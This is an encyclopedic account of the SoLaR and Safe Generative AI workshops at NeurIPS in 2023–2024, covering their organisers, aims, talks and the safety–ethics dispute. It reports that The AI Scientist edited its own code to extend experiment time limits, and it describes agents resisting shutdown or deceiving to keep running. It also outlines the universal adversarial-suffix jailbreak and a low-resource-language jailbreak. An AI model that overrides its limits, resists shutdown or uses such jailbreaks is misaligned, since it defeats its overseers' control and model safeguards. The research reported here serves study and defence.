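# The SoLaR and Safe Generative AI workshops at NeurIPS, 2023–2024

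## The three workshops and the two research communities behind them

Researchers held three one-day workshops on the risks of generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) in December 2023 and December 2024. The workshops took place at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. Two were called Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR), and the other was called Safe Generative AI. They drew their subject matter from two research communities that both want to prevent AI from doing harm but often disagree about which harms matter most. The AI safety community works chiefly on keeping increasingly capable systems under control and preventing their misuse. The FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) community chiefly studies how AI systems already in use affect people.

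### What a NeurIPS workshop is

The main NeurIPS conference presents finished, peer-reviewed papers and publishes them in its proceedings. Workshops take place after the main conference. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2023* (Lin, Lourentzou et al., 2023) describes them as informal venues for work in progress, lasting seven to nine hours, on topics their organisers propose. Workshops should not repeat work from the main conference, even in invited talks.

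Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues (2023) report in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* that the chairs accepted only 58 of 167 workshop proposals that year, including SoLaR, and that many strong proposals were about language models. In 2024 the chairs accepted only 56 of 204, according to Salim, Han and colleagues (2024) in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*.

Getting a paper into a workshop is much easier. McAllister and Gal (2023), in *Your NeurIPS Workshop was Accepted*, put the usual acceptance rate at 50 to 90% of submissions and urge organisers to forgive thin experiments where the idea is new. They also explain that authors are willing to show unfinished work because they can still publish it elsewhere. Formal publication often stops an author from sending a longer version of the same paper to a conference or journal, but NeurIPS publishes no workshop proceedings, and organisers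 usually declare their workshops non-archival. A researcher can therefore present a preliminary result in December and submit the full paper the following year, so workshop programmes tend to show what a field is working on before its journals and proceedings do. These programmes are an imperfect guide to new work, though, since McAllister and Gal also advise setting the deadline after the main conference has sent out its decisions, to attract papers it rejected.

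The table gives the basic facts. Posters are the usual form of presentation, and organisers single out some papers for spotlights or orals.

| Workshop | Date | City | Papers | Singled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLaR | 16 December 2023 | New Orleans | 60 | 16 spotlights |
| SoLaR | 14 December 2024 | Vancouver | 71 | 6 spotlights |
| Safe Generative AI | 15 December 2024 | Vancouver | 171 | 9 orals |

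The paper counts come from the NeurIPS programme pages for *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* in 2023 and 2024 and for *Safe Generative AI*. The Safe Generative AI page has 180 entries, but it lists each of the nine orals a second time as a poster. Even so, that workshop had more papers than the two SoLaR workshops combined. Seven papers appear at both 2024 events under the same or nearly the same title, so some authors presented the same work on consecutive days.

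### Two communities and their vocabulary

Both communities use the word alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims and respect the values that people intend, but they came to it by different routes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety community to philosophical writing about superintelligence, especially by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the concerns in that writing into technical questions. One is reward hacking, where a system scores well on its training objective without doing what its designers wanted. Another is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check.

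FATE research grew out of studies of deployed systems. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) cites work on face-analysis software with unequal error rates across race and gender, and on a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. These are near-term harms, a term that also covers loss of privacy, misinformation and poor service to some languages and groups. FATE research takes a sociotechnical approach, which means studying a system together with the people and institutions around it. Roytburg and Miller write that when a system fails, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look for the historical inequities that the system encodes and scales up.

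Two more terms recur throughout the programmes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model to give answers people prefer. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF, among other things, to make a model refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway.

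### The dispute of 2023

SoLaR began in 2023, the year the two communities argued most publicly. That May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Silva quotes two remarks from the same year that show why critics objected. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he thought machines overtaking people was a more serious threat than bias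 and discrimination. An editorial in *Nature* took the opposite view and called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The editorial rests on what Roytburg and Miller call the Distraction Argument. According to this argument, talent, money and political attention are finite, so devoting them to a speculative catastrophe takes them away from harms that are already happening. Those harms fall disproportionately on marginalised people, who must then wait for justice until someone has dealt with the speculative risk.

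This has not held up well as a claim about public opinion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the argument premise by premise and concludes that it is largely unsupported, partly because search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and ethics organisations had kept their funding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which existential-risk narratives increased participants' worry about catastrophe without reducing their worry about current harms.

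Institutions have more trouble than individuals attending to two concerns at once. Silva's best example is the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish, which list the capabilities that require a company to add safeguards. These frameworks generally cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no trigger for racial discrimination, however widespread it becomes, although Silva notes that NVIDIA and Cohere do cover discriminatory outcomes. The frameworks show that a ranking of risks can end up in rules that companies act on, though they do not prove that talk of extinction caused the omission. Neither search trends nor Hoes and Gilardi's experiment would detect such a ranking in company rules.

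The safety community argues that research has to come before a serious failure. With most technologies, society can wait for something to go wrong and then regulate, but if a system became capable enough to resist correction, society might not recover from the first serious failure. Bostrom, as Roytburg and Miller summarise him, argues that alignment work cannot wait for superintelligence to exist because its possible outcomes range so widely, from benevolent to catastrophic. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answers the *Nature* editorial with a principle from ordinary risk management, that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. It also asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk.

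Much then depends on how likely catastrophe is, and experts disagree about that. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers each averaged above 3. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should concern themselves with such risks. The survey did not treat FATE researchers as a separate group, so it measures how unusual the safety community's view is but not what its FATE critics believe.

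Some researchers reject the choice. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing and near-term systems could worsen existential risks from other sources, without superintelligence. The methods also overlap. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found a large body of safety work on practical problems of current systems, including robustness to attack and interpretability.

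Safety training covers widely spoken languages far better than others. In a paper at the first SoLaR workshop, Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that translating a forbidden request into a poorly covered language could jailbreak GPT-4. The same gap that had mainly disadvantaged speakers of those languages had become a security risk for everyone.

The two communities share methods but still disagree about priorities, and part of the disagreement is over what "safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses the term "Catastrophic Conception" for definitions that limit the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. Under such a definition, a biased hiring tool falls outside the field. Roytburg and Miller add that, from an engineering standpoint, calls for justice or inclusivity can be too vague to act on when designing or training a model.

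### Measuring the divide

Two recent studies quantify the split using conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Neither covers workshops without published proceedings, so both exclude the papers in the table above.

Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. They then linked researchers who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of collaborations were with other safety researchers, and among ethics researchers, 68.2% were with other ethics researchers. The 83.1% figure is higher than both, so it cannot be their average, and the two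 lower figures are the more cautious estimates.

The distance between the two communities also shows in their co-authorship links. Chains of at most five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. They emphasize the network's dependence on a few go-betweens, since the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities. But shuffled labels gave 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the structure of the network and little from the divide. Another reason for caution is that 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both lists, so either many researchers work in both communities or the keywords separate them poorly.

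Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. They more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, the two years of the workshops. Ethics papers grew more slowly, from 318 to 1,213, so safety research did not displace ethics research in absolute terms. The ethics share stayed roughly steady at 5 to 7% overall, but fell to 4.2% at the machine-learning and language-processing conferences.

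Safety abstracts also mention harm to people or social groups far less often than ethics abstracts do (11.3% against 77.8%). Part of this gap follows from Silva's definitions, which treat ethics research as research on harms to people and groups and do not count catastrophic risk by itself as a mention of social harm. More surprisingly, very few of the safety papers at these conferences directly address the catastrophes at the centre of the 2023 dispute. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers, while only 28 papers (1.3%) cover controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

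## Organisers and stated aims

### Who ran the workshops

NeurIPS lists twelve organisers for the first SoLaR workshop: Usman Anwar, Su Lin Blodgett, Samuel Bowman, Alan Chan, Xin Chen, Yawen Duan, Kawin Ethayarajh, Jakob Foerster, Robert Kirk, David Krueger, Roberta Raileanu and Laura Ruis. They included senior people from both communities, as Krueger and Bowman work on alignment and Blodgett studies bias in language technology.

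Krueger co-wrote *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), which proves that almost any simplified objective lets a system raise its score while doing worse at the real task. Blodgett led *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), which examined four sets of test sentences for measuring stereotypes in language models and found that many sentences did not clearly test a stereotype. Bowman is harder to classify as an alignment researcher than Krueger, because he helped build CrowS-Pairs, one of the four sets Blodgett's paper criticised.

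Anwar, Krueger, Chan, Duan, Kirk and Chen stayed on as organisers for 2024, while Bowman and Blodgett left. NeurIPS lists six new organisers: Yejin Choi, Maarten Sap, Abulhair Saparov, Kayo Yin, Liwei Jiang and Valentina Pyatkin. Choi and Sap, the most senior of the newcomers, study the social and moral behaviour of language models, a subject that could fit either community's research. Choi had spoken at the 2023 workshop about whether models can keep secrets and serve people with differing values. Sap had shown in 2019 that hate-speech detectors were more likely to flag tweets in African American English as offensive. He also co-organised the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, held on the same day as SoLaR 2024, which according to NeurIPS (2024) was about how to align AI with values that often conflict.

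The 2024 team still had strong ties to alignment research. Anwar, Saparov, Chan, Choi and Krueger had worked on *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long survey of open problems. Yoshua Bengio, who helped run Safe Generative AI, had also worked on the survey.

The Safe Generative AI workshop had a smaller team of eight: Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio, Bonaventure F. P. Dossou, Yilun Du, Dianbo Liu, Ling Pan, Tailin Wu and Dinghuai Zhang. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, was by far the most prominent. Most of the others build generative models or apply them to science. Emmanuel Bengio, Pan and Zhang had worked with Yoshua Bengio on generative flow networks, which propose many different candidates in scientific searches, such as the search for a drug molecule. Wu uses generative models to simulate and control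 physical systems. Dossou's research comes closest to near-term harms because he works on African languages, which language models serve poorly. Nobody on the team specialised in bias or fairness, as Blodgett does.

### What they asked for

A call for papers is good evidence of the work its organisers hoped to attract, but much weaker evidence of what took place at the workshop, because authors choose what to submit and reviewers choose what to accept. Both 2024 calls also allowed submissions on topics they did not list.

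In their description of the 2023 workshop, the SoLaR organisers stated a commitment to "fairness, equity, accountability, transparency, and safety", which is mostly FATE vocabulary. They wanted researchers to address the risks of language models from the early stages of development, and they invited submissions from philosophy, law and policy. They did not name the FATE or AI safety communities.

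One of the SoLaR organisers' two goals in 2024 was to promote dialogue between research communities. Their examples were dialogue between the AI safety and FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) communities, and between technical and policy researchers. They also planned a panel on whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing language models that approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A safety researcher might answer no for fear of losing control of such a system, and a FATE researcher might answer no because of how its harms would be distributed.

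SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024) lists thirteen topics, including privacy, bias and exclusion, working conditions for crowdworkers who label data, interpretability, labour-market disruption and language models for poorly covered languages. Although the team included several alignment researchers, alignment comes up only twice, once together with safety and robustness and once as a subject for philosophers.

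For most topics the organisers cited a few example papers, about fifty in all. One is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), a founding text for critics of large language models. It argues that ever larger models use a great deal of energy, absorb the prejudices of their training data and produce fluent text without understanding it. The organisers cited it as an example of work on the effects of deployment, and Krueger's reward-hacking paper as an example of work on alignment. They also cited "Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon". At least eleven of the papers come from the two main conferences on AI ethics, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

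However, the list is only a rough guide, because several works appear twice and some citation numbers in the call point to the wrong entry. For example, the alignment topic cites a paper on removing duplicate text from training data to protect privacy.

The organisers divided submissions into two tracks. The technical track was for experiments, algorithms and mathematical theory. The sociotechnical track was for qualitative studies, policy proposals and conceptual work, and the organisers told authors that anything suitable for FAccT or AIES would fit there. Each track had its own reviewers, so a legal scholar did not have to satisfy a reviewer who expected experiments.

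Each track could include both safety and FATE research, as the organisers wanted. A statistical test for gender bias would go to the technical track, and a philosophical paper on what alignment means would go to the sociotechnical one. The split did less for the organisers' other aim of bringing technical and policy people together, at least until the authors met at the workshop.

The rules of the two 2024 workshops differed in other ways:

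| | SoLaR 2024 | Safe Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Language models and related systems | Generative models of all kinds |
| Topics listed | 13 | 10 |
| Separate tracks | Technical and sociotechnical | None mentioned |
| Maximum length | 5 pages | 8 pages |
| Already published work | Non-scientific papers from outside the main machine-learning venues | Not accepted |

SoLaR's exception for published work let people from other disciplines, such as philosophers and lawyers, present finished articles to machine-learning researchers who would probably never have come across them otherwise. Safe Generative AI had no such exception, and its organisers did not mention law, policy or philosophy among their topics.

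The organisers of the Safe Generative AI Workshop (2024) open their website with the safety community's central worry, writing that many AI researchers believe advanced AI could endanger society, "especially if these systems become smarter than humans". But the seven "key concerns" they list all apply to models already in use. They are harmful or biased content, adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail), privacy and security, bias and fairness, the ethics of deployment, poor performance on unfamiliar inputs, and too much confidence in what models produce. The list does not include alignment, deception or loss of control.

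The Safe Generative AI Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2024) repeats these seven and adds robustness and reliability, evaluation, and "safe exploration", with scientific discovery as the example. Safe exploration means letting a system try new actions without causing serious damage while it learns. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included both safe exploration and poor performance on unfamiliar inputs, so the call covers part of the safety community's technical agenda.

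The email announcement described the workshop differently from the website. In a mailing-list post of 21 August 2024, *Neurips safe generative AI workshop*, Liu (2024) invited papers on AI safety related to large language models, multimodal models (which handle images as well as text), RLHF and reinforcement learning. The post groups topics by type of model and training method and does not mention bias, privacy or any other harm, so a fairness researcher who read only the email could have missed that the workshop covered their subject.

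The submissions were broader than the call's list of topics. NeurIPS lists an accepted paper on how honest models can learn to reward hack, a subject absent from the call. Counting the topics in the call would therefore understate how much alignment work reached the workshop.

### Whether the subject was new

The Safe Generative AI organisers justified their workshop partly by its novelty. They wrote in their NeurIPS description that generative AI had raised serious safety concerns over the previous two years but that "there has been no workshop focusing on this topic" in that time.

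Taken literally, this is wrong. SoLaR had met at the same conference a year earlier, with talks and papers on jailbreaks, privacy attacks and bias in language models, and the Safe Generative AI organisers count such models as generative AI. Outside NeurIPS, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2023) announced a workshop on Responsible Language Models for 26 February 2024, also in Vancouver, with bias, privacy and security among its topics.

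Several more workshops on related subjects took place at NeurIPS 2024, but it would be unfair to hold those against the statement, which reads like part of the original proposal. NeurIPS (2024) set a 7 June deadline for proposals and announced its decisions on 12 July, so Liu and his colleagues could not have known when they applied which other proposals would succeed.

The statement would have been defensible if it had referred more narrowly to generative AI across text, images and science. SoLaR was about language models and systems built on them. Safe Generative AI also covered image generators such as Stable Diffusion and scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither SoLaR 2023 nor the AAAI workshop was meant to cover that whole range.

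By December 2024, several other workshops covered related topics. The organisers of Red Teaming GenAI listed security holes, discriminatory outputs, privacy breaches and copyright violations as examples of what red-teaming can uncover. A workshop on responsible multimodal models dealt with false or harmful output from systems that generate images, video and audio. The fifth workshop in a series on algorithmic fairness focused on how to measure fairness, including in large generative models.

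The closest thing to a FATE counterpart of Safe Generative AI was Evaluating Evaluations, held on the same day. According to NeurIPS's *Evaluating Evaluations*, its organisers were concerned that no standard existed for assessing the social impact of systems that generate text, images, audio and video. The lead organisers of EvalEval, as the group calls itself, were Avijit Ghosh and Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face and Zeerak Talat of the university MBZUAI. In its *Call for Tiny Papers* (2024), the group asked for two-page papers on subjects such as unequal performance across groups, the labour of content moderators and the environmental cost of models. These topics have little in common with the Safe Generative AI list beyond privacy and unequal treatment, though both teams were concerned with the effects of the same kinds of model.

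Bowman and Blodgett, who had represented different sides of SoLaR in 2023, both had papers at NeurIPS that day. Bowman's paper, on steering language models after deployment, was at Safe Generative AI. NeurIPS lists Blodgett's, which had twenty authors, at Evaluating Evaluations. This fits the split in Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data, though two papers are weak evidence about a whole field.

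### After 2024

SoLaR moved from NeurIPS to the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), a more specialised meeting, for its third edition, held in Montreal on 10 October 2025. SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) keeps the thirteen topics, the two tracks and the repeated reference-list entries from 2024. The description on the main SoLaR (2025) page returns to the 2023 wording and no longer mentions the safety and FATE communities or the aim of bringing them together.

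The three invited speakers still covered the concerns of both communities. Yulia Tsvetkov spoke about the safety and ethics of language-model agents in health care. Golnoosh Farnadi had helped organise the algorithmic fairness workshop at NeurIPS 2024. David Duvenaud's talk, "Alignment is Not Enough", dealt with how institutions and states might seek power once AGI exists. This topic concerns both communities because a perfectly obedient AI system could still serve an institution that abuses its power.

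NeurIPS hosted a similar workshop, ResponsibleFM, in Mexico City on 30 November 2025. Its organisers promised to address "fairness, accountability, transparency, and safety" in language and multimodal models, combining SoLaR's theme with a range of models closer to Safe Generative AI's. Its organising committee shared no members with either earlier workshop, but Choi was one of its advisers and Yoshua Bengio was a keynote speaker. CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, had a parallel series, *ReGenAI*, which held its second edition in June 2025. The papers from that edition include one on saving energy in training and another on toxic material in image-text datasets.

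Neither SoLaR nor Safe Generative AI seems to have continued into 2026. COLM (2026) scheduled its workshops for 9 October in San Francisco, but there seems to be no public announcement of a fourth SoLaR. Neither name is among the 102 workshops on the preliminary list from NeurIPS (2026), which run from 11 to 13 December in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. The organisers may still have been interested, since the NeurIPS chairs accepted only about a quarter of proposals or fewer at each site. NeurIPS has also limited workshops to eight organisers, the number Safe Generative AI had, so SoLaR would have had to drop four of its twelve.

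## Invited speakers and panels

Organisers choose their invited speakers, so the choice of speakers reflects their priorities more directly than the accepted papers do. It is still rough evidence, because some people decline invitations and a speaker may not discuss the work that earned the invitation. The three workshops had fifteen invited talks in total, each in a 40-minute slot. NeurIPS lists a video for each talk. SoLaR also published titles for all eleven of its talks and abstracts for three, but Safe Generative AI published neither. For most talks, the best written evidence of what was said is the title, if there was one, and what the speaker was publishing at the time.

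### SoLaR 2023

Diyi Yang opened the first workshop with "LLM As A Cultural Interlocutor?" Earlier that year she had helped build Multi-VALUE, which rewrites standard American English in the grammar of 50 English dialects so that researchers can measure how much worse a model performs on them. Deborah Raji spoke next, on "Grounded Evaluations for Assessing Real-World Harms." Her talk has no published abstract, but the title fits *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a 2022 paper she co-wrote. The paper argues that policymakers too readily assume AI products work, when many harms come from products that fail to do what their makers advertise.

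Andy Zou's "Universal Jailbreaks" was on the same subject as a July 2023 paper by Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their algorithm adds a string of characters to a forbidden request and repeatedly changes the string, keeping the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", because a model that begins by agreeing tends to continue. The strings often look like gibberish, and a single string can work for many requests. Strings that the researchers found using openly available models also worked, with varying success, on commercial chatbots whose internals they could not see.

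Owain Evans's talk was titled "Can LLMs reason without Chain-of-Thought?" A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The question matters for alignment because people can check written reasoning for signs of deception, but not reasoning that a model never writes down. Evans had recently published evidence for both answers. In *Taken out of context* (2023), he and his co-authors trained models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one that always answers in German. Some models could then imitate a chatbot when the prompt only named it. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A.

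Yejin Choi's talk was one of two that combined the concerns of both communities. It addressed both keeping secrets and whose values a model should follow. Choi had just co-written *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), which found that GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time in contexts where people would not.

The NeurIPS page for *Economic Disruption and Alignment of LLMs* (2023), by the economist Anton Korinek, has no abstract, but he had given written evidence to a US Senate forum six weeks earlier. In that evidence, *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* (2023), he told senators that ensuring the safety of AI systems was "important, but not enough", because the country also had to prepare its workers. He described a "honeymoon period" in which AI made office workers more productive and few of them had lost their jobs to it. He did not expect this to last, and he warned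 that democracy might depend on sharing the gains. Korinek is harder to classify because mass unemployment caused by future systems is not usually listed among either near-term harms or catastrophes. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argued for bringing the subject into AI safety.

The workshop also had a one-hour panel. NeurIPS's *Panel on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research* (2023) lists the participants but no discussion question. Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab Cohere for AI, moderated. The panelists were David Bau, who studies how models store facts; Roger Grosse, who had recently worked on tracing a model's outputs back to its training data; Vinodkumar Prabhakaran of Google, who studies social and cultural bias in language technology; and Stella Biderman, who led EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and openly releases language models.

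### SoLaR 2024

Been Kim, of Google DeepMind, gave the first talk, "Towards Interpretability for Humanity". Her research shows why interpretability is hard to assign to one community. Her earlier method, TCAV, tests how much a concept that people understand, such as stripes, affects an image classifier's decision. An auditor could use it to look for the influence of gender or race. In 2023 she and her colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. That work is closer to the safety community's interest in understanding systems more capable than people.

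Zico Kolter then spoke about the robustness of language models. He had helped develop the attack behind Zou's talk the year before, and in 2024 he and Zou worked on a defence called circuit breakers. Circuit breakers disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful output, rather than training the model to refuse, so that a jailbroken model produces nothing useful.

Rida Qadri of Google was concerned with cultural erasure and Western bias. In her SoLaR abstract, she recommended studying how communities already adapt AI to their own purposes. She also criticised evaluation metrics that miss the nuances of the social behaviour they are supposed to measure, and wanted interfaces that encourage people to question and "playfully subvert" the technology.

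In his talk, Peter Henderson of Princeton used the word "alignment" in an unusual sense, to mean the fit between machine learning and the law. He asked whether algorithms comply with existing rules and whether lawmakers understand the technology well enough to write rules that work. His examples of harm were disinformation, social bias and support for authoritarian regimes. Henderson also co-authored a paper on machine unlearning for AI safety at the same workshop.

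### The two UK trials

Hannah Rose Kirk of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute, gave the last talk of 2024, "A Tale of Two RCTs" (randomised controlled trials). The talk covered research on how people use AI for political information and whether it changes their beliefs, and separate research on whether human-like, personalised AI influences behaviour. The published studies that best match her abstract both appeared in 2025, so their final numbers may differ from any she showed in Vancouver.

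The closest match on politics is *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues. They surveyed 2,499 people in the UK and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. In trials with 2,858 people, talking to a chatbot increased belief in true political statements and reduced belief in false ones about as much as searching the internet did.

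That result is reassuring about people who look for information, but less so about models instructed to persuade. A related paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested such models on UK adults, who rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. In the treatment group, the model argued for a set position using one of eight strategies. Conversation shifted opinion more than a written AI message did, by 2.94 percentage points with GPT-4o and 3.60 with GPT-4.5. These relative gains of 41% and 52% imply that the message shifted opinion by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. Participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

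Kirk's second subject matches *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), on which she is lead author. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. Here the trait was relationship-seeking, or how far the model behaved as if it wanted a bond with the user. By varying the vector's strength, the researchers could test different doses, much as in a drug trial. They also randomised whether the AI was personalised and what kind of conversation people had with it.

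Talking to relationship-seeking AI made people 5.83 percentage points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46). The effect was largest at moderate doses. To check these self-reports, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI at the end. On average, relationship-seeking AI had no significant effect on how often they did so, partly because people given the most distant version also said goodbye unusually often. The trial is therefore better evidence of what people say they intend than of attachment in their behaviour.

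### Safe Generative AI

The Safe Generative AI organisers scheduled their four invited talks back to back in the morning and held no panel. Yoshua Bengio's "opening remarks" were given as long a slot as the other talks, and Max Tegmark followed him. Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024) reports that Tegmark had said a month earlier that whoever built AGI first would lose control of it. He also expected the American and Chinese governments to impose safety standards before that happened.

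Chelsea Finn and Dawn Song are harder to classify. Finn works mainly on robot learning, but she helped develop direct preference optimisation (2023), a simpler alternative to RLHF that trains a model directly on people's choices between answers. She also co-authored a SoLaR 2023 paper on evading detectors of AI-written text, which is a problem for schools that already use such detectors. Song is a computer-security researcher whose work covers privacy and attacks on models. According to *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), she had argued for a sociotechnical approach to responsible AI in a short talk at that meeting.

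### How the workshops divided the time

The table sorts each talk by its abstract where possible, otherwise by its title, and as a last resort by the speaker's work at the time. Alignment here includes preventing misuse, so it covers jailbreaks. The "both" column lists talks that connected the two sets of concerns or discussed methods useful to each.

| Workshop | Alignment | Near-term harms | Both | Panel |
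|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLaR 2023 | 80 min (Zou, Evans) | 80 min (Yang, Raji) | 80 min (Choi, Korinek) | 60 min |
| SoLaR 2024 | 40 min (Kolter) | 80 min (Qadri, Henderson) | 80 min (Kim, Kirk) | 60 min |
| Safe Generative AI | 80 min (Bengio, Tegmark) | 0 min | 80 min (Finn, Song) | None |

The even split at SoLaR 2023 depends on how the speakers are classified. Counting job losses as a near-term harm would move Korinek to that column and bring it to 120 minutes. The lead for near-term harms in 2024 is just as sensitive to classification. Kirk's institute was set up to study the dangers of the most capable models, and Kim's field, interpretability, is a large part of alignment research. Moving Kirk and Kim to the alignment column would put it ahead by 120 minutes to 80. Under any reasonable classification, both communities had substantial time at both SoLaR workshops.

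Safe Generative AI's programme leaned more clearly towards alignment, assuming Bengio and Tegmark spoke about their usual concerns. Even if Finn and Song had both spoken only about near-term harms, the two subjects would have had equal coverage. This is surprising because the workshop's website listed mostly near-term harms as its key concerns.

### The 2024 panel on AGI

SoLaR's 2024 panel brought together people from both communities to discuss whether pursuing AGI-like language models is socially responsible. The organisers called the topic timely because several leading companies had made AGI their explicit goal. The panel included Bengio, who opened Safe Generative AI the next day; Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face and a co-author of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"; and Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia. Jakob Foerster of Oxford,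 who had helped organise the first SoLaR, moderated.

There seems to be no published transcript of the SoLaR panel. The podcast muckrAIkers' *NeurIPS 2024 Wrapped* (2024), recorded eight days after the panel, advertised it as "a spicy SoLaR panel" and spent about 17 minutes on it, more than on any other topic in an episode about the whole conference. The panellists' publications show what each thought around that time, but not what they said to one another in Vancouver.

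Mitchell objected to giving AI systems too much autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), published two months after the panel, she and three colleagues rank systems by how much control people hand over. The levels range from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to an agent that writes and runs its own code. They argue that risks to safety, privacy and security grow with each level, because people have fewer chances to catch a mistake. They do not object to agents over which people keep meaningful control.

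She also co-wrote *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which argues that researchers do not agree on what AGI means, so pursuing it gives a false impression of consensus and hides choices about whom the technology should serve. The paper recommends more specific goals and a greater say for the people affected.

Bengio was also worried about autonomy, but mainly because he feared losing control of systems more capable than people. An agent with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off, since it could no longer achieve that goal, and it may deceive people to keep running. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world and assign them probabilities, and another would use those theories to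 answer questions. It could also check other AI systems by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. Bengio was still promoting the idea at Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026).

Mitchell and Bengio probably agreed on much of the answer. SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an account of a Paris conference held two months after the panel, reports that both warned against the unchecked pursuit of AGI and wanted regulators to scrutinise AI much as the US Food and Drug Administration scrutinises medicines. But Bengio's alternative, a Scientist AI, answers only one of Mitchell's objections. It would have little autonomy, but a system that could explain and predict almost anything would still be extremely general, and somebody would still have to decide whom it served. It might also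 become harmful, because a developer could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and having a program carry out the answer.

Clune was the panellist most committed to building general AI. His 2019 paper on "AI-generating algorithms" proposed reaching it by having AI systems invent their own learning methods and training problems. Four months before the panel, he and Foerster, the moderator, had helped write *The AI Scientist* (2024). The system it describes is nearly the opposite of Bengio's, despite the similar name, because it generates research ideas, writes and runs the code to test them, and drafts the papers. In some runs, when an experiment hit its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

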